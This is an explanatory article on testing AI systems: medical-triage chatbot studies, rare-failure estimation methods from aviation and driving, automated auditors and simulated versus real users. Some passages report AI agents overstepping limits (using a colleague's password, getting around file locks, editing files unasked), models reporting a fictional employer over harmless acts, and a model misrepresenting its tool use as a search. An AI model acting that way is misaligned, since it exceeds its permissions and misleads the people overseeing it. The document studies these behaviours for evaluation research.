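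OpenAI made a similar objection after publication. Healthcare Brew (2026) quotes a spokesperson who called the design "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company said it had designed ChatGPT Health for conversations in which patients can answer follow-up questions.

*Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested how much the format mattered. The team could not get access to ChatGPT Health, so they gave the unaltered version of each of the 60 cases to six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used the original prompt and also rewrote the cases as a patient might phrase them, keeping all the facts. A physician compared the rewrites with the originals, and the team replaced eight that had changed the urgency or content. The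 models answered the rewritten messages either freely or with a single letter. Two of the six, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, also served as graders, converting all the free answers into letters.

The table shows what share of responses to the emergency cases were not urgent enough. The ChatGPT Health figures are calculated from the published counts and cover all 16 variations.

| Emergency | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's words, free answer | Six models, patient's words, one letter |
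|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, symptoms only | 94% | 67% | 100% | 83% |
| Asthma, with test results | 81% | 0% | 38% | 0% |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0% | 0% | 63% | 0% |
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 31% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| All four | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

For the same six models, the rate ranged from 17% to 50% depending on the format. Much of the increase with free answers came from how the graders handled conditional advice. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones at once, get seen the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they could not check. The graders, told to score only the main recommendation, counted this as "within 24 to 48 hours". A physician who reviewed a sample of the answers considered such advice safe. However, the models wrote a new answer for each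 format, so their advice may have changed too.

Across all 60 cases, answering freely instead of choosing a letter made little difference to the models' accuracy with the original wording (81% versus 82%), but lowered it with the patient's wording (79% versus 84%). Rewording alone did not lower accuracy, which counts against the assumption that more natural messages necessarily produce worse results.

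An early version of the paper claimed that natural interaction "rescues" triage. In the first experiment, the team used an asthma case it had written itself. Three models recommended emergency care in 0% to 24% of runs when they had to choose a letter, but in every run when they answered freely. On Ramaswamy's cases the effect was reversed, and the team withdrew the general claim. Because a forced-choice format can raise or lower the score depending on the case, an evaluator can't correct for it by adding a fixed number of points.

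The format does not explain all the errors. For asthma with test results, ChatGPT Health under-triaged the patient in 13 of 16 responses, while the other six models made no mistakes in 12 responses to essentially the same prompt. That points to a weakness in the product as it was in January. Changing the format also did not solve the asthma case without test results, but the dispute there is partly medical. The study had removed the test results from the message but kept the same correct answer, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues' physician did not agree that this patient needed the emergency department immediately.

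In *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026) gave all 960 prompts to OpenEvidence, a tool for physicians that looks up medical sources. It under-triaged in 12.5% of its responses to emergencies, all in versions without test results, and reassurance from family or friends had no detectable effect. In 65 responses it declined to choose a level, an answer the four-letter scale does not include. The original format therefore did not cause every system to miss emergencies at a high rate.

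Neither retest settles OpenAI's objection, because none of the systems could ask a question and use the patient's answer. In Fraile Navarro and colleagues' experiment, 37% of the free answers contained a question, and 60% made the advice depend on something the patient had not yet checked. The team suggests writing the patient's replies in advance, so that every model that asks about a glucose reading gets the same reading. Such a test could show whether conversation prevents missed emergencies or delays the right advice.

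In January 2026, ChatGPT Health gave insufficiently urgent advice to one kind of asthma patient in nearly every variation, even when the message included worrying test results. The headline figure of 52% is not a reliable estimate of how often it missed emergencies, and it is weak evidence about current models. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May, improved substantially on GPT-5.3 Instant in health evaluations, but most of those evaluations are the company's own.

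Other chatbots have also missed emergencies. Those in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) under-triaged emergencies in 23 responses and reported high confidence every time, so a health service that reviewed only uncertain answers would have missed these mistakes. By contrast, nearly all of the 22 models in *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* recognised both of its emergencies every time, but none got more than 48% of the self-care cases right. ChatGPT Health and OpenEvidence similarly over-triaged patients who could have stayed at home, in 65% and 68% of responses. Excessive caution with minor complaints is thus a more consistent finding across these products than missed emergencies.

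### From an effect to its importance in use

A well-controlled variation can show that a detail changes the advice, but how much this matters to a health service also depends on how often the detail occurs. In ChatGPT Health's borderline cases, reassurance raised the share of changed advice by 10 points. If a fifth of a service's users mentioned a reassuring relative and half of all enquiries were borderline, the effect would change the advice in about $0.10 \times 0.2 \times 0.5$, or one enquiry in 100. If only 2% mentioned one and a tenth of enquiries were borderline, it would be one in 5,000. The stress test measures the 10-point effect, but not how often users mention a reassuring relative or how many enquiries are borderline.

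*Generating Population-Linked Case Vignettes From Nationwide Triage Data* describes a way to supply some of the missing information. The researchers used all contacts with 116117, Germany's on-call medical service, and weighted each test case by the number of real assessments it represents. They also included rare emergencies. An evaluator could use such weights to estimate how often a weakness would affect callers with similar problems. However, people normally contact 116117 about problems they consider urgent but not immediately life-threatening, and chatbot users may bring a different mix. A health service would still need to count its own enquiries, including how many mention a relative who thinks it is only indigestion.

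## Searching for failures and estimating how often they occur

Aircraft designers and car makers dealt with rare failures long before chatbots existed. Their systems almost always work, but one failure can kill people. A simulator can produce hundreds of crashes for engineers to study without showing how often a crash would happen on the road. Both industries therefore needed methods for finding failures and separate methods for estimating how common they are.

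### How little a clean record proves

Suppose that a system completes 1,000 test runs without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^{1000}$. A tester can rule out any rate that would make the record less than 5% likely. For $n$ runs, the highest rate that survives is

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

which is about 0.3% for 1,000 runs. A patient-advice system with that record could still fail three people a night if it handled 1,000 enquiries a night.

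Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation. The benchmark for human drivers was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the figure in *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, a trade-press account of the report. Self-driving cars would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they are no more deadly than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

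One death during testing would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the rate for human drivers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test driving alone cannot demonstrate safety before a car goes on sale.

Even 275 million failure-free miles would count as evidence only if they resembled the driving that customers do. Miles on dry motorways are weak evidence of how a car will handle city streets in snow. The software would also have to stay the same throughout, because a major update would split the record into two shorter ones for different systems. The runs must also be independent, and repeated runs of the same few situations, such as the two emergencies in the ChatGPT Health study, are not.

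### From a described situation to a test run

*Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) proposes varying driving situations deliberately instead of waiting for them to occur on the road. Engineers first need to know the vehicle's operational design domain, the set of conditions in which it may drive itself. For one car, that might be motorways in daylight, below a certain speed and without snow. The domain determines what the tests have to describe. Tests of a motorway system need to include different weather, while tests of a parking garage system may need to describe only the building's layout.

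The engineers then describe each situation at three levels of detail. The functional scenario in this table comes from Menzel and colleagues, and the numbers are invented.

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| Functional scenario, in words | A car follows a truck in the right-hand lane of a two-lane motorway, in a curve |
| Logical scenario, with ranges | Curve radius 500–900 m, truck speed 60–90 km/h, gap 20–100 m |
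| Concrete scenario, with single values | Curve radius 650 m, truck speed 80 km/h, gap 35 m |

Safety experts can discuss the first version and notice what is missing. Engineers use the ranges to specify the conditions in which the car has to work. A simulator can run only the last version, which becomes a test case once someone adds a pass criterion, such as never coming within 15 metres of the truck. *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) mentions a car manufacturer that specified logical scenarios in this way for a lane-keeping system, based on a United Nations regulation.

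Engineers can also use the levels in reverse. *Toward a Consistent Taxonomy for Scenario-Based Development and Test Approaches* (2021) describes recording an ordinary drive, picking out the concrete situations in it and assigning each to a logical scenario. With enough recordings, engineers can count how often each kind of situation occurs.

The number of concrete scenarios grows very quickly with the number of parameters. Dividing each of the three ranges above into 20 steps gives 8,000 runs, and adding three more parameters, such as rain, light and the truck's braking, raises the total to 64 million. The same growth limits factorial designs. Menzel and colleagues point out that the usual methods for choosing representative values don't settle how much testing is enough. Most of the 64 million runs would be uneventful, so engineers prefer to concentrate their computing time on scenarios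 near the failures.

### Searching for the most probable failure

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a method that searches for the most probable sequence of events that ends in a failure. Searching for just any failure would be less useful, because it is easy to make a car crash in a simulator by having an oncoming driver swerve into the car's lane at the last moment. The method needs a simulator, a search algorithm and a reward that measures how well the search is going.

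1. The simulator places the system in a starting situation.
2. At each time step, the search chooses a disturbance, meaning something the system does not control, such as a gust of wind or another driver's turn. The simulator then works out how the system responds.
3. The search receives the logarithm of the disturbance's probability as a reward. This is a small penalty for a common disturbance and a large one for a rare one.
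4. If the run ends in a failure, the search receives a large bonus. Otherwise it pays a penalty equal to the distance by which the system avoided failure.
5. The search repeats this thousands of times. It returns most often to openings that have earned high rewards, but keeps trying some new ones.

If $x_t$ is the disturbance at time $t$, $s_t$ the situation at that moment, $R_E$ the bonus and $d$ the distance from failure, the total reward for a run is

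$$G = \sum_{t} \log p(x_t \mid s_t) + \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in failure,} \\ -d & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities. Suppose one crash requires three disturbances with a probability of 0.1 each, and another requires a single disturbance with a probability of 0.0001. The first sequence has a probability of 0.001, ten times that of the second, so it scores higher in the search. The distance penalty guides the search before it has found any failure, because a miss by 300 feet scores higher than a miss by 3,000.

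Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS. They defined a failure as a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft pass within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The simulated pilots obeyed every instruction, taking five seconds to respond to the first and three seconds to respond to later ones. The search controlled how they flew the rest of the time. A statistical model built from US radar data supplied the starting positions for two aircraft and the probability of each manoeuvre.

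The search found a near-collision in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters and 25 of 100 three-aircraft encounters. Random simulation found none in two-aircraft encounters with the same computing time.

Many of the failures resulted from timing. In one, the system issued an instruction to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five-second delay before the pilot responded, so the pilot climbed towards the other aircraft from below. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three pilots received the same instruction, so none of them gained vertical distance from the others. This happened because the aircraft coordinated in pairs, and each could receive conflicting messages from the other two. The developers already knew about this flaw and were working on it, which is good evidence that the search finds real problems and not just quirks of the simulator.

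Neither 18% nor 25% is a collision rate. In a separate study, random simulation of almost six million encounters put the chance of a near-collision under a later version of ACAS X at about 0.017% per encounter, roughly a thousandth of the search's figure. The search's figure was so much higher because the search chose the pilots' manoeuvres to cause near-collisions.

The probabilities that guide the search can also be wrong. Some near-collisions began with a pilot suddenly climbing or diving towards an aircraft that was about to pass safely. Lee and colleagues believe this is even rarer than their model implied, because real pilots get an earlier warning of nearby traffic, which the simulator left out. In the 82 two-aircraft encounters where the search found no near-collision, one may have been impossible from the starting positions, or the search may have missed it.

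A variant of the method runs two systems side by side and looks for situations where only one fails. From 2,700 starting positions, the team found ten that led to a near-collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS, and 22 that led to one with TCAS but not with ACAS X. The random simulations also favored ACAS X, which reduced the chance of a near-collision by 17% to 54%. The search also showed where and why ACAS X was weaker. It tends to wait longer before alerting pilots, which avoids many unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when aircraft are climbing or descending fast. Its designers could then judge whether fewer unnecessary alerts were worth that risk. In September 2018, the US standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X as the replacement for TCAS.

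### Turning failures into a rate

Importance sampling finds failures efficiently and still gives an unbiased estimate of how often they occur. The tester runs dangerous cases far more often than they occur in reality, then weights each result to correct for this.

Suppose that a truck sheds its load in front of the car once in 10,000 runs, and the car fails 10% of the time when this happens. The situation then contributes

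$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times \frac{1}{10} = \frac{1}{100{,}000},$$

or one failure in 100,000 runs. Random testing would need about ten million runs to produce 100 of these failures. A tester who sets up the situation on purpose needs about 1,000.

In general, let $f(x_i)$ be 1 if run $i$ fails and 0 if it does not. Let $p(x_i)$ be the real frequency of that kind of run and $q(x_i)$ its frequency in the test. The estimated failure rate is

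$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(x_i)\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

If half of 2,000 test runs include a shed load, each of those runs has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. If 100 of them fail, their weights add up to 0.02, and dividing by 2,000 again gives a failure rate of one in 100,000.

The other 1,000 runs, of ordinary driving, each have a weight of almost 2. A single failure among them would add about one in 1,000 to the estimate, a hundred times as much as all the shed-load runs combined. If none of them fails, the upper limit from the rule of three ($3/n$) is still a failure rate of 0.3% in ordinary driving. The 2,000 runs therefore give a precise estimate of failures from shed loads but only a loose limit on failures from other causes. Importance sampling works well when the tester has already found the situations that cause most of the failures, which is one reason to search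 for them first.

The estimate also depends on how often each condition occurs in real use. If trucks shed their loads once in 1,000 runs instead of once in 10,000, their contribution to the failure rate is ten times as large, however carefully the tester measured the 10%. These frequencies can come from radar records in aviation and from traffic recordings held by car makers.

### Models that test other models

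Researchers have built similar searches for language models. Usually one model writes the scenarios and plays the user, a second is the system under test, and a third judges what happened.

Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues at BMW and the Technical University of Munich tested assistants that find restaurants or control a car's windows and lights (*Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications*, 2026). A driver might say "Direct me to an Italian restaurant, rated minimum 4", and the assistant fails if it suggests a Chinese restaurant or invents one. Each test starts as a list of features, such as the type of venue, the minimum rating, how polite the driver is and whether words are missing. Eight features with five settings each make over 390,000 combinations, and testing them all at five seconds per test would take more than 20 days.

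Their search begins with random combinations of features, which a language model turns into spoken requests. After scoring the assistant's replies, the program mixes and alters the features of the requests the assistant handled worst, then tests the new requests. Across more than a million tests, which also covered general chatbots and dangerous questions, guided search found substantially more failures than random testing in nearly every set-up. However, it kept finding the same few kinds of failure. When the team also rewarded requests that differed from earlier failures, the search found fewer failures but more kinds. A developer who wants to fix the assistant would probably prefer the second result, although its lower failure count makes the assistant look more reliable.

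Petri, a tool from Anthropic, works from a researcher's description of a situation, written in a few sentences, instead of a list of features. An auditor model invents the details, plays the users, makes up tool outputs and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. In a pilot with 14 models and 111 instructions, some models tried to report their fictional employer for acts that the scenario described as harmless, such as dumping clean water into the ocean. A few such transcripts are enough to show a developer that the behaviour exists.

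Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, used a similar auditor to find out whether coding agents do more than their users ask. To make the situation believable, the auditor took over partway through 100 real programming sessions and steered each towards one of three situations:

- The user only asks questions, and the agent should not change any files.
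- The agent's password fails, and a colleague's is in a nearby file.
- The agent needs to edit a file that someone has locked.

The three agents changed files after being asked only a question in 6% to 31% of sessions, used the colleague's password in 1% to 6%, and got around the lock in 87% to 94%. Results varied far more between situations than between agents. Some of the password figures are low partly because the agent never came across the password in several sessions.

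An agent might reasonably mistake a locked file for a technical fault, so Lim and Neo repeated the test with a written rule against editing locked files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped trying to get around the lock entirely, but Kimi K3 still tried in 13 of 100 sessions. This difference between the agents is useful to know even without data on how often programmers lock files.

Other tools adjust their tests as results come in. *CART* (2026) reports that an adaptive search exposed weaknesses that replaying a fixed set of prompts missed, especially in DeepSeek, Gemini and GLM models. *Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (2026) gives more weight to failures with worse consequences, and draws on rare-event simulation from engineering.

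Generated tests can be faulty, just as hand-written ones can. *ProbeAgent* (2026) describes a system that writes executable tests for agents and groups the failures by cause. A review of its tests found invalid ones that had passed the automatic checks, so a developer should confirm that a reported failure is real before trying to fix it.

### Why the real frequencies are missing

Importance sampling can turn these results into failure rates only if someone knows how often each situation occurs. For coding agents, this means knowing how often a user asks a question without wanting a change, or how often the agent can access a colleague's password. People can type anything into a chatbot, and what they type changes as they learn what it can do. The best records are the developers' own logs, which outsiders cannot normally see.

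Without those frequencies, the overall score depends on the mix of scenarios the test's writers chose, as any average does when tasks differ in difficulty. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) recommends using its scores mainly to compare models, because the mix of scenarios behind them is "largely arbitrary". *CART* likewise warns that the share of tests its search devotes to a problem does not show how common the problem is in use.

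Researchers can avoid the difficulty by estimating only how often a model gives harmful replies to a single prompt. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this with importance sampling. The researchers alter a model internally so that it gives harmful replies more often, collect samples from the altered version, and weight each reply by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000, whereas 500 samples from the original model would usually include no harmful replies. They can calculate the weights because a language model assigns a probability to every reply it could give. No such probability exists for the prompts that people will send, so the method does not estimate how often anyone will send the prompt being tested.

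Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, define an artificial population of prompts instead. Their program turns random numbers into strings of words and word fragments, and looks for prompts that make a model ramble or repeat itself at great length. It keeps the prompts in each batch that do this most, generates similar ones and repeats the process. If it keeps a tenth each time, three rounds reach behaviour with a probability of $0.1^3$, or one in 1,000. Researchers can use this method to compare models on equal terms, but hardly anyone types random strings, and Eshra and colleagues state that the results do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in use.

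In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. They measure how likely each prompt is to produce a harmful reply, then use the highest of these probabilities to predict the highest in a much larger set. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast for requests about dangerous substances was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. The method assumes that the small and large sets come from the same source. That was true in the experiment, where a language model wrote all the prompts for a given substance, but a developer's test prompts may differ greatly from what users send.

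### Replaying real conversations

A developer with enough real traffic can estimate rates directly. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, using about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases. They cut each conversation off after a randomly chosen user message and had the new model write the next reply. A grader then counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Because the messages were a random sample of real use, the share of bad replies was an estimate of the rate without any weighting.

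OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) compares estimates made before each release with what the model did in real use. The typical estimate was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. OpenAI predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2, or 21 times as many. Most of that error came from differences between the test set-up and the live product, which OpenAI expects to reduce.

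For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall as the replay. The replay was more useful when behaviour changed, and those are the cases a developer most needs to know about before a release. It gave the better estimate for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

Replay cannot replace a search for rare failures. OpenAI puts the method's limit at about one failure in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a sample of a million. Outsiders also lack access to OpenAI's private conversations. When the team used a public collection called WildChat instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, but the estimates were still accurate enough to be useful to an independent auditor.

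A health service could combine a search with its own records to estimate how often a failure occurs. Suppose a search finds that the patient-advice system often misses a possible heart attack when the patient mentions chest pressure only in the third message, after two about heartburn tablets. The search kept only conversations that failed, so the service should first measure the failure rate on new conversations of this kind. If the rate is 10%, and staff find 20 enquiries that fit the pattern among 100,000 past ones (one in 5,000), the system would miss one such emergency in every 50,000 enquiries. For a service that handles 1,000 enquiries a night, that is one every 50 nights. A count of only 20 is imprecise, so the true interval could be anywhere from about 30 to 80 nights. This estimate excludes emergencies that the system misses for reasons the search didn't find.

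## Checking test results against real people and real use

Most of the tests described so far leave out the user or use a language model to simulate one. Researchers have started giving the same tasks to people to see whether the results hold.

### Ten medical scenarios and 1,298 people

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten everyday scenarios, such as a 20-year-old student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. They revised the scenarios until they agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions that each patient should consider.

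Each participant played the patient in up to two scenarios. The team randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Each of the four groups gave 600 answers.

When the models received the full text of a scenario, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. If a third of the chatbot users named one, about 47% of the control group did.

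The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, and people using the models did so in fewer than 44.2%. The control group did about as well as the people using the models on this question.

The 60-point gap in naming conditions probably exaggerates the problem. An answer counted as right if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, and wrong guesses carried no penalty, so longer lists had an advantage. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. For the course of action, everyone had to pick one option, and the gap was about 12 points. For Llama 3, this gap was not statistically significant.

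### Where the information was lost

The team also checked how often a relevant condition came up at any point in the conversations.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model names a relevant condition when working alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one in conversation with a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Person names one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

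On average, scores fell by about 26 points between the scenario and the model's replies, and by at least another 34 between the replies and the person's answer.

Part of the initial loss happened because users left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with only partial information. In seven of those, the user added symptoms later. One participant whose scenario described gallstones never told the model where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. The models also made mistakes. One recommended both an incomplete US telephone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation.

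Two participants described the same brain haemorrhage to GPT-4o, which told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues present this as inconsistency in response to very similar messages, though only the second participant said that the headache had come on suddenly. That is an important warning sign, and a doctor would have asked about it. Even without that detail, the first message deserved better advice, since it mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light.

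Even when a model suggested the right condition, many people did not use it. The models offered an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of them were correct. Of the conditions participants listed at the end, 38.7% were correct, so participants were barely better than chance at picking out the right suggestion. Giving the model more medical knowledge would not have helped these users much unless it had also made clear which possibility mattered most.

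Participants who had used GPT-4o did worse than the control group at naming conditions, but they were more likely to recommend chatbots to friends or family for medical purposes. Asking users for their opinion would therefore not have exposed the problem.

### Two tests that failed to predict the result

Bean and colleagues then checked whether medical exam questions would have predicted how well people did with the models. They picked 236 questions from MedQA that involved the same conditions as the scenarios. The models usually reached the 60% pass mark, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well people did with them in the matching scenarios. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%.

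The correlation is weak partly because there were so few questions. Only six were about tinnitus, and a true score of 80% has a standard error of 16 points on six questions. Scores that noisy would not correlate strongly with any other measure. The gap between exam scores and users' scores is more convincing, because the exam score for naming conditions was higher in all 30 combinations of model and scenario.

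The team also repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient in 300 conversations. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right action 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for human participants. Their choices were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right action or all ten chose a wrong one.

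Simulated patients were a poor guide to which scenarios people would find difficult. When choosing an action, people using GPT-4o did about 10 points better on scenarios where simulated patients did 30 points better. For naming conditions, the two groups' results were unrelated.

The human participants were also acting. Nobody was in pain, and each person received £2.25. A real patient might be too frightened to read a long reply carefully, but could also answer questions the scenario did not cover, such as whether the pain gets worse when lying down. The experiment is strong evidence that testing a model alone can badly overestimate how much it helps people, but weaker evidence about how often patients at home would choose the wrong care.

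### Newer models

Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, so all three models are now old. They expected newer models to score higher on medical benchmarks but did not know whether users would benefit.

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with people and current models. The closest is *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*, a trial with 6,360 participants that Huazhong University of Science and Technology ran in China between April and July 2025. Participants answered a question about diagnosis and urgency without help, then again after using either a DeepSeek model or a search engine. This design can show whether each tool improved a person's own answer, which Bean's experiment could not. No results appear to be available yet, and the DeepSeek models are no longer current.

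In *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026) tested models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in July 2026, using four scripted patient cases they had written. The cases opened with vague, often misspelled messages. One patient said they were throwing up and suspected food poisoning, then revealed over later messages that they had diabetes and had skipped their insulin.

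In nine of 12 conversations, the model's first reply gave advice on home care before the patient had answered any questions. In the vomiting case, none of the three models began by asking about long-term illness or regular medicines. They did much better when the opening message sounded alarming. All three answered "chest hurt" with a list of emergency signs and some questions.

Hua and colleagues then added a short instruction telling the models to ask about urgency before giving advice. Early home-care advice no longer appeared in any of the 12 conversations, so an evaluator who tested the models without the instruction would have misjudged a product that included it. Even with the instruction, only one of the three models asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines at the start.

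This was a small demonstration of four cases, each run once per model and condition. Early advice is not always dangerous, since many of the replies also asked questions, and the models corrected eight of nine unsafe plans once the patient mentioned them. The results suggest that current models can still give advice before they have enough information, but they don't show whether people now make better use of the replies.

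### Simulated customers compared with real ones

Customer-service tests such as τ-bench also depend on a language model to play the user. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play the user on 165 τ-bench tasks and compared them with 31 user simulators. The agent was always GPT-5.2, so differences in the results came from the users.

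The simulators were too polite and helpful. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15% of people's messages, and 1% were short, compared with 29%. A simulator might open with a full name, email address, order number and purchase date, while a person might ask for help with a return and give a first name. People complained when they were annoyed, whereas simulators tended to suggest another approach.

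The team combined measures of style, behaviour, task success and user ratings into a score from 0 to 100. Different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0. Generally better models were not reliably better at imitating users. Describing human habits in one simulator's prompt to make it more realistic lowered its score from 70.9 to 64.6.

The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. The higher figure comes from the most favourable of many simulators, so it overstates the typical gap, but the agent still succeeded more often with most general-purpose models acting as users than with people. Its success rate was lower with four models trained specifically to imitate people or play roles. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to those models' trouble following the task instructions, so a lower rate is not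 necessarily more realistic.

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, found that changing only the model that simulates the user could move an agent's score by almost nine percentage points. With GPT-4o as the agent, the success rate on τ-bench's retail tasks was 67.0% when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A company that tested two agents with different simulators could easily mistake the simulators' effect for a difference between the agents.

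The team then gave 18 of the tasks to people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. To measure how well simulated users predicted the results, they sorted the tasks into six levels of difficulty and calculated

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i} w_i\,\big|s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}}\big|,$$

where $s_i$ is the agent's success rate at level $i$ and $w_i$ is the share of human conversations at that level. The absolute values stop errors in opposite directions from cancelling out. Suppose an agent succeeds on 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones with simulated users, but on 60% and 40% with people. Both averages are 50% if the two kinds are equally common, yet the simulation is wrong by 20 points on each.

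The study used three tasks at each level of success with simulated users, from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50% by design. With US participants, the agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, about five points less. But the average error across the levels was 15.1 points. On tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated users, it succeeded with people 30.8% of the time. On tasks with 60% simulated success, it succeeded with people 39.0% of the time.

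Luck probably accounts for some of the surprise on the hardest tasks. The team classed a task as hardest if the agent failed it in all five simulated runs, and a task with a true success rate of 20% would fail five times in a row about a third of the time. Such a task would usually look easier in a new set of runs, whether or not real people took part. Luck explains less of the drop on the moderately difficult tasks.

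The average also hid differences between groups of customers. The agent succeeded on 50.6% of tasks from white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% from Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the second group had only 22 members. The overall difference remained after the team accounted for age, education and experience with AI. A simulator that always writes the same polite English would not have revealed this difference.

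Testing with simulated users can even lead developers to work on the wrong problem. Seshadri and colleagues examined 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. The agent was at fault in 49% of the failures with simulated users but only 24.5% of those with people, where the user had more often misunderstood or left something out. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would work on how the agent carries out requests and might neglect its ability to clear up confusion.

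In Zhou and colleagues' study, τ-bench marked some conversations as failures, but users judged 71% of these successful. Some of those users had probably reached a valid solution that did not match the one database state the test accepts. Others may have been wrong, because a customer cannot see whether the agent changed the right record. An evaluator therefore needs both the database check and the customer's view, and should look more closely at the cases where they conflict.

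### What simulated users are still good for

Simulated users remain useful for finding faults quickly and for repeating the same test after every change to a product. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set that includes easy and hard tasks from each domain. If the agents rank in the same order with people, the developer can rely more on the larger simulation. If the rankings differ, the simulated results may have misled the team, which is why the human check should come before any decision to launch.

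Training user simulators on real conversations can make them more useful. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, used two kinds of simulated user to train otherwise identical assistants. One was an ordinary language model told to play a person, and the other was trained on messages people had sent to chatbots. The team then asked 283 people to compare the assistants.

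The assistant trained with the role-playing model won 51% of comparisons with the original, untrained assistant, which is no clear improvement. Its scores rose during training only because it got better at dealing with the role-playing model. The assistant trained with the simulator based on human messages won 58%. The assistants were small models, so the size of the benefit may differ for current products.

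Using several simulators also helps if they behave differently from one another. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (Mehri, Laban and colleagues, 2026) compared 24 simulators with 5,000 real conversations about coding and another 5,000 about writing. The study grouped conversations by what the user did, such as giving feedback or adding background information, and measured how far each simulator's mix of behaviours differed from that of real users. Zero means an identical mix. For coding, the difference was 0.246 for the best simulator and only 0.028 between two groups of real users. Combining simulators with complementary habits produced a more realistic mix than either had alone.

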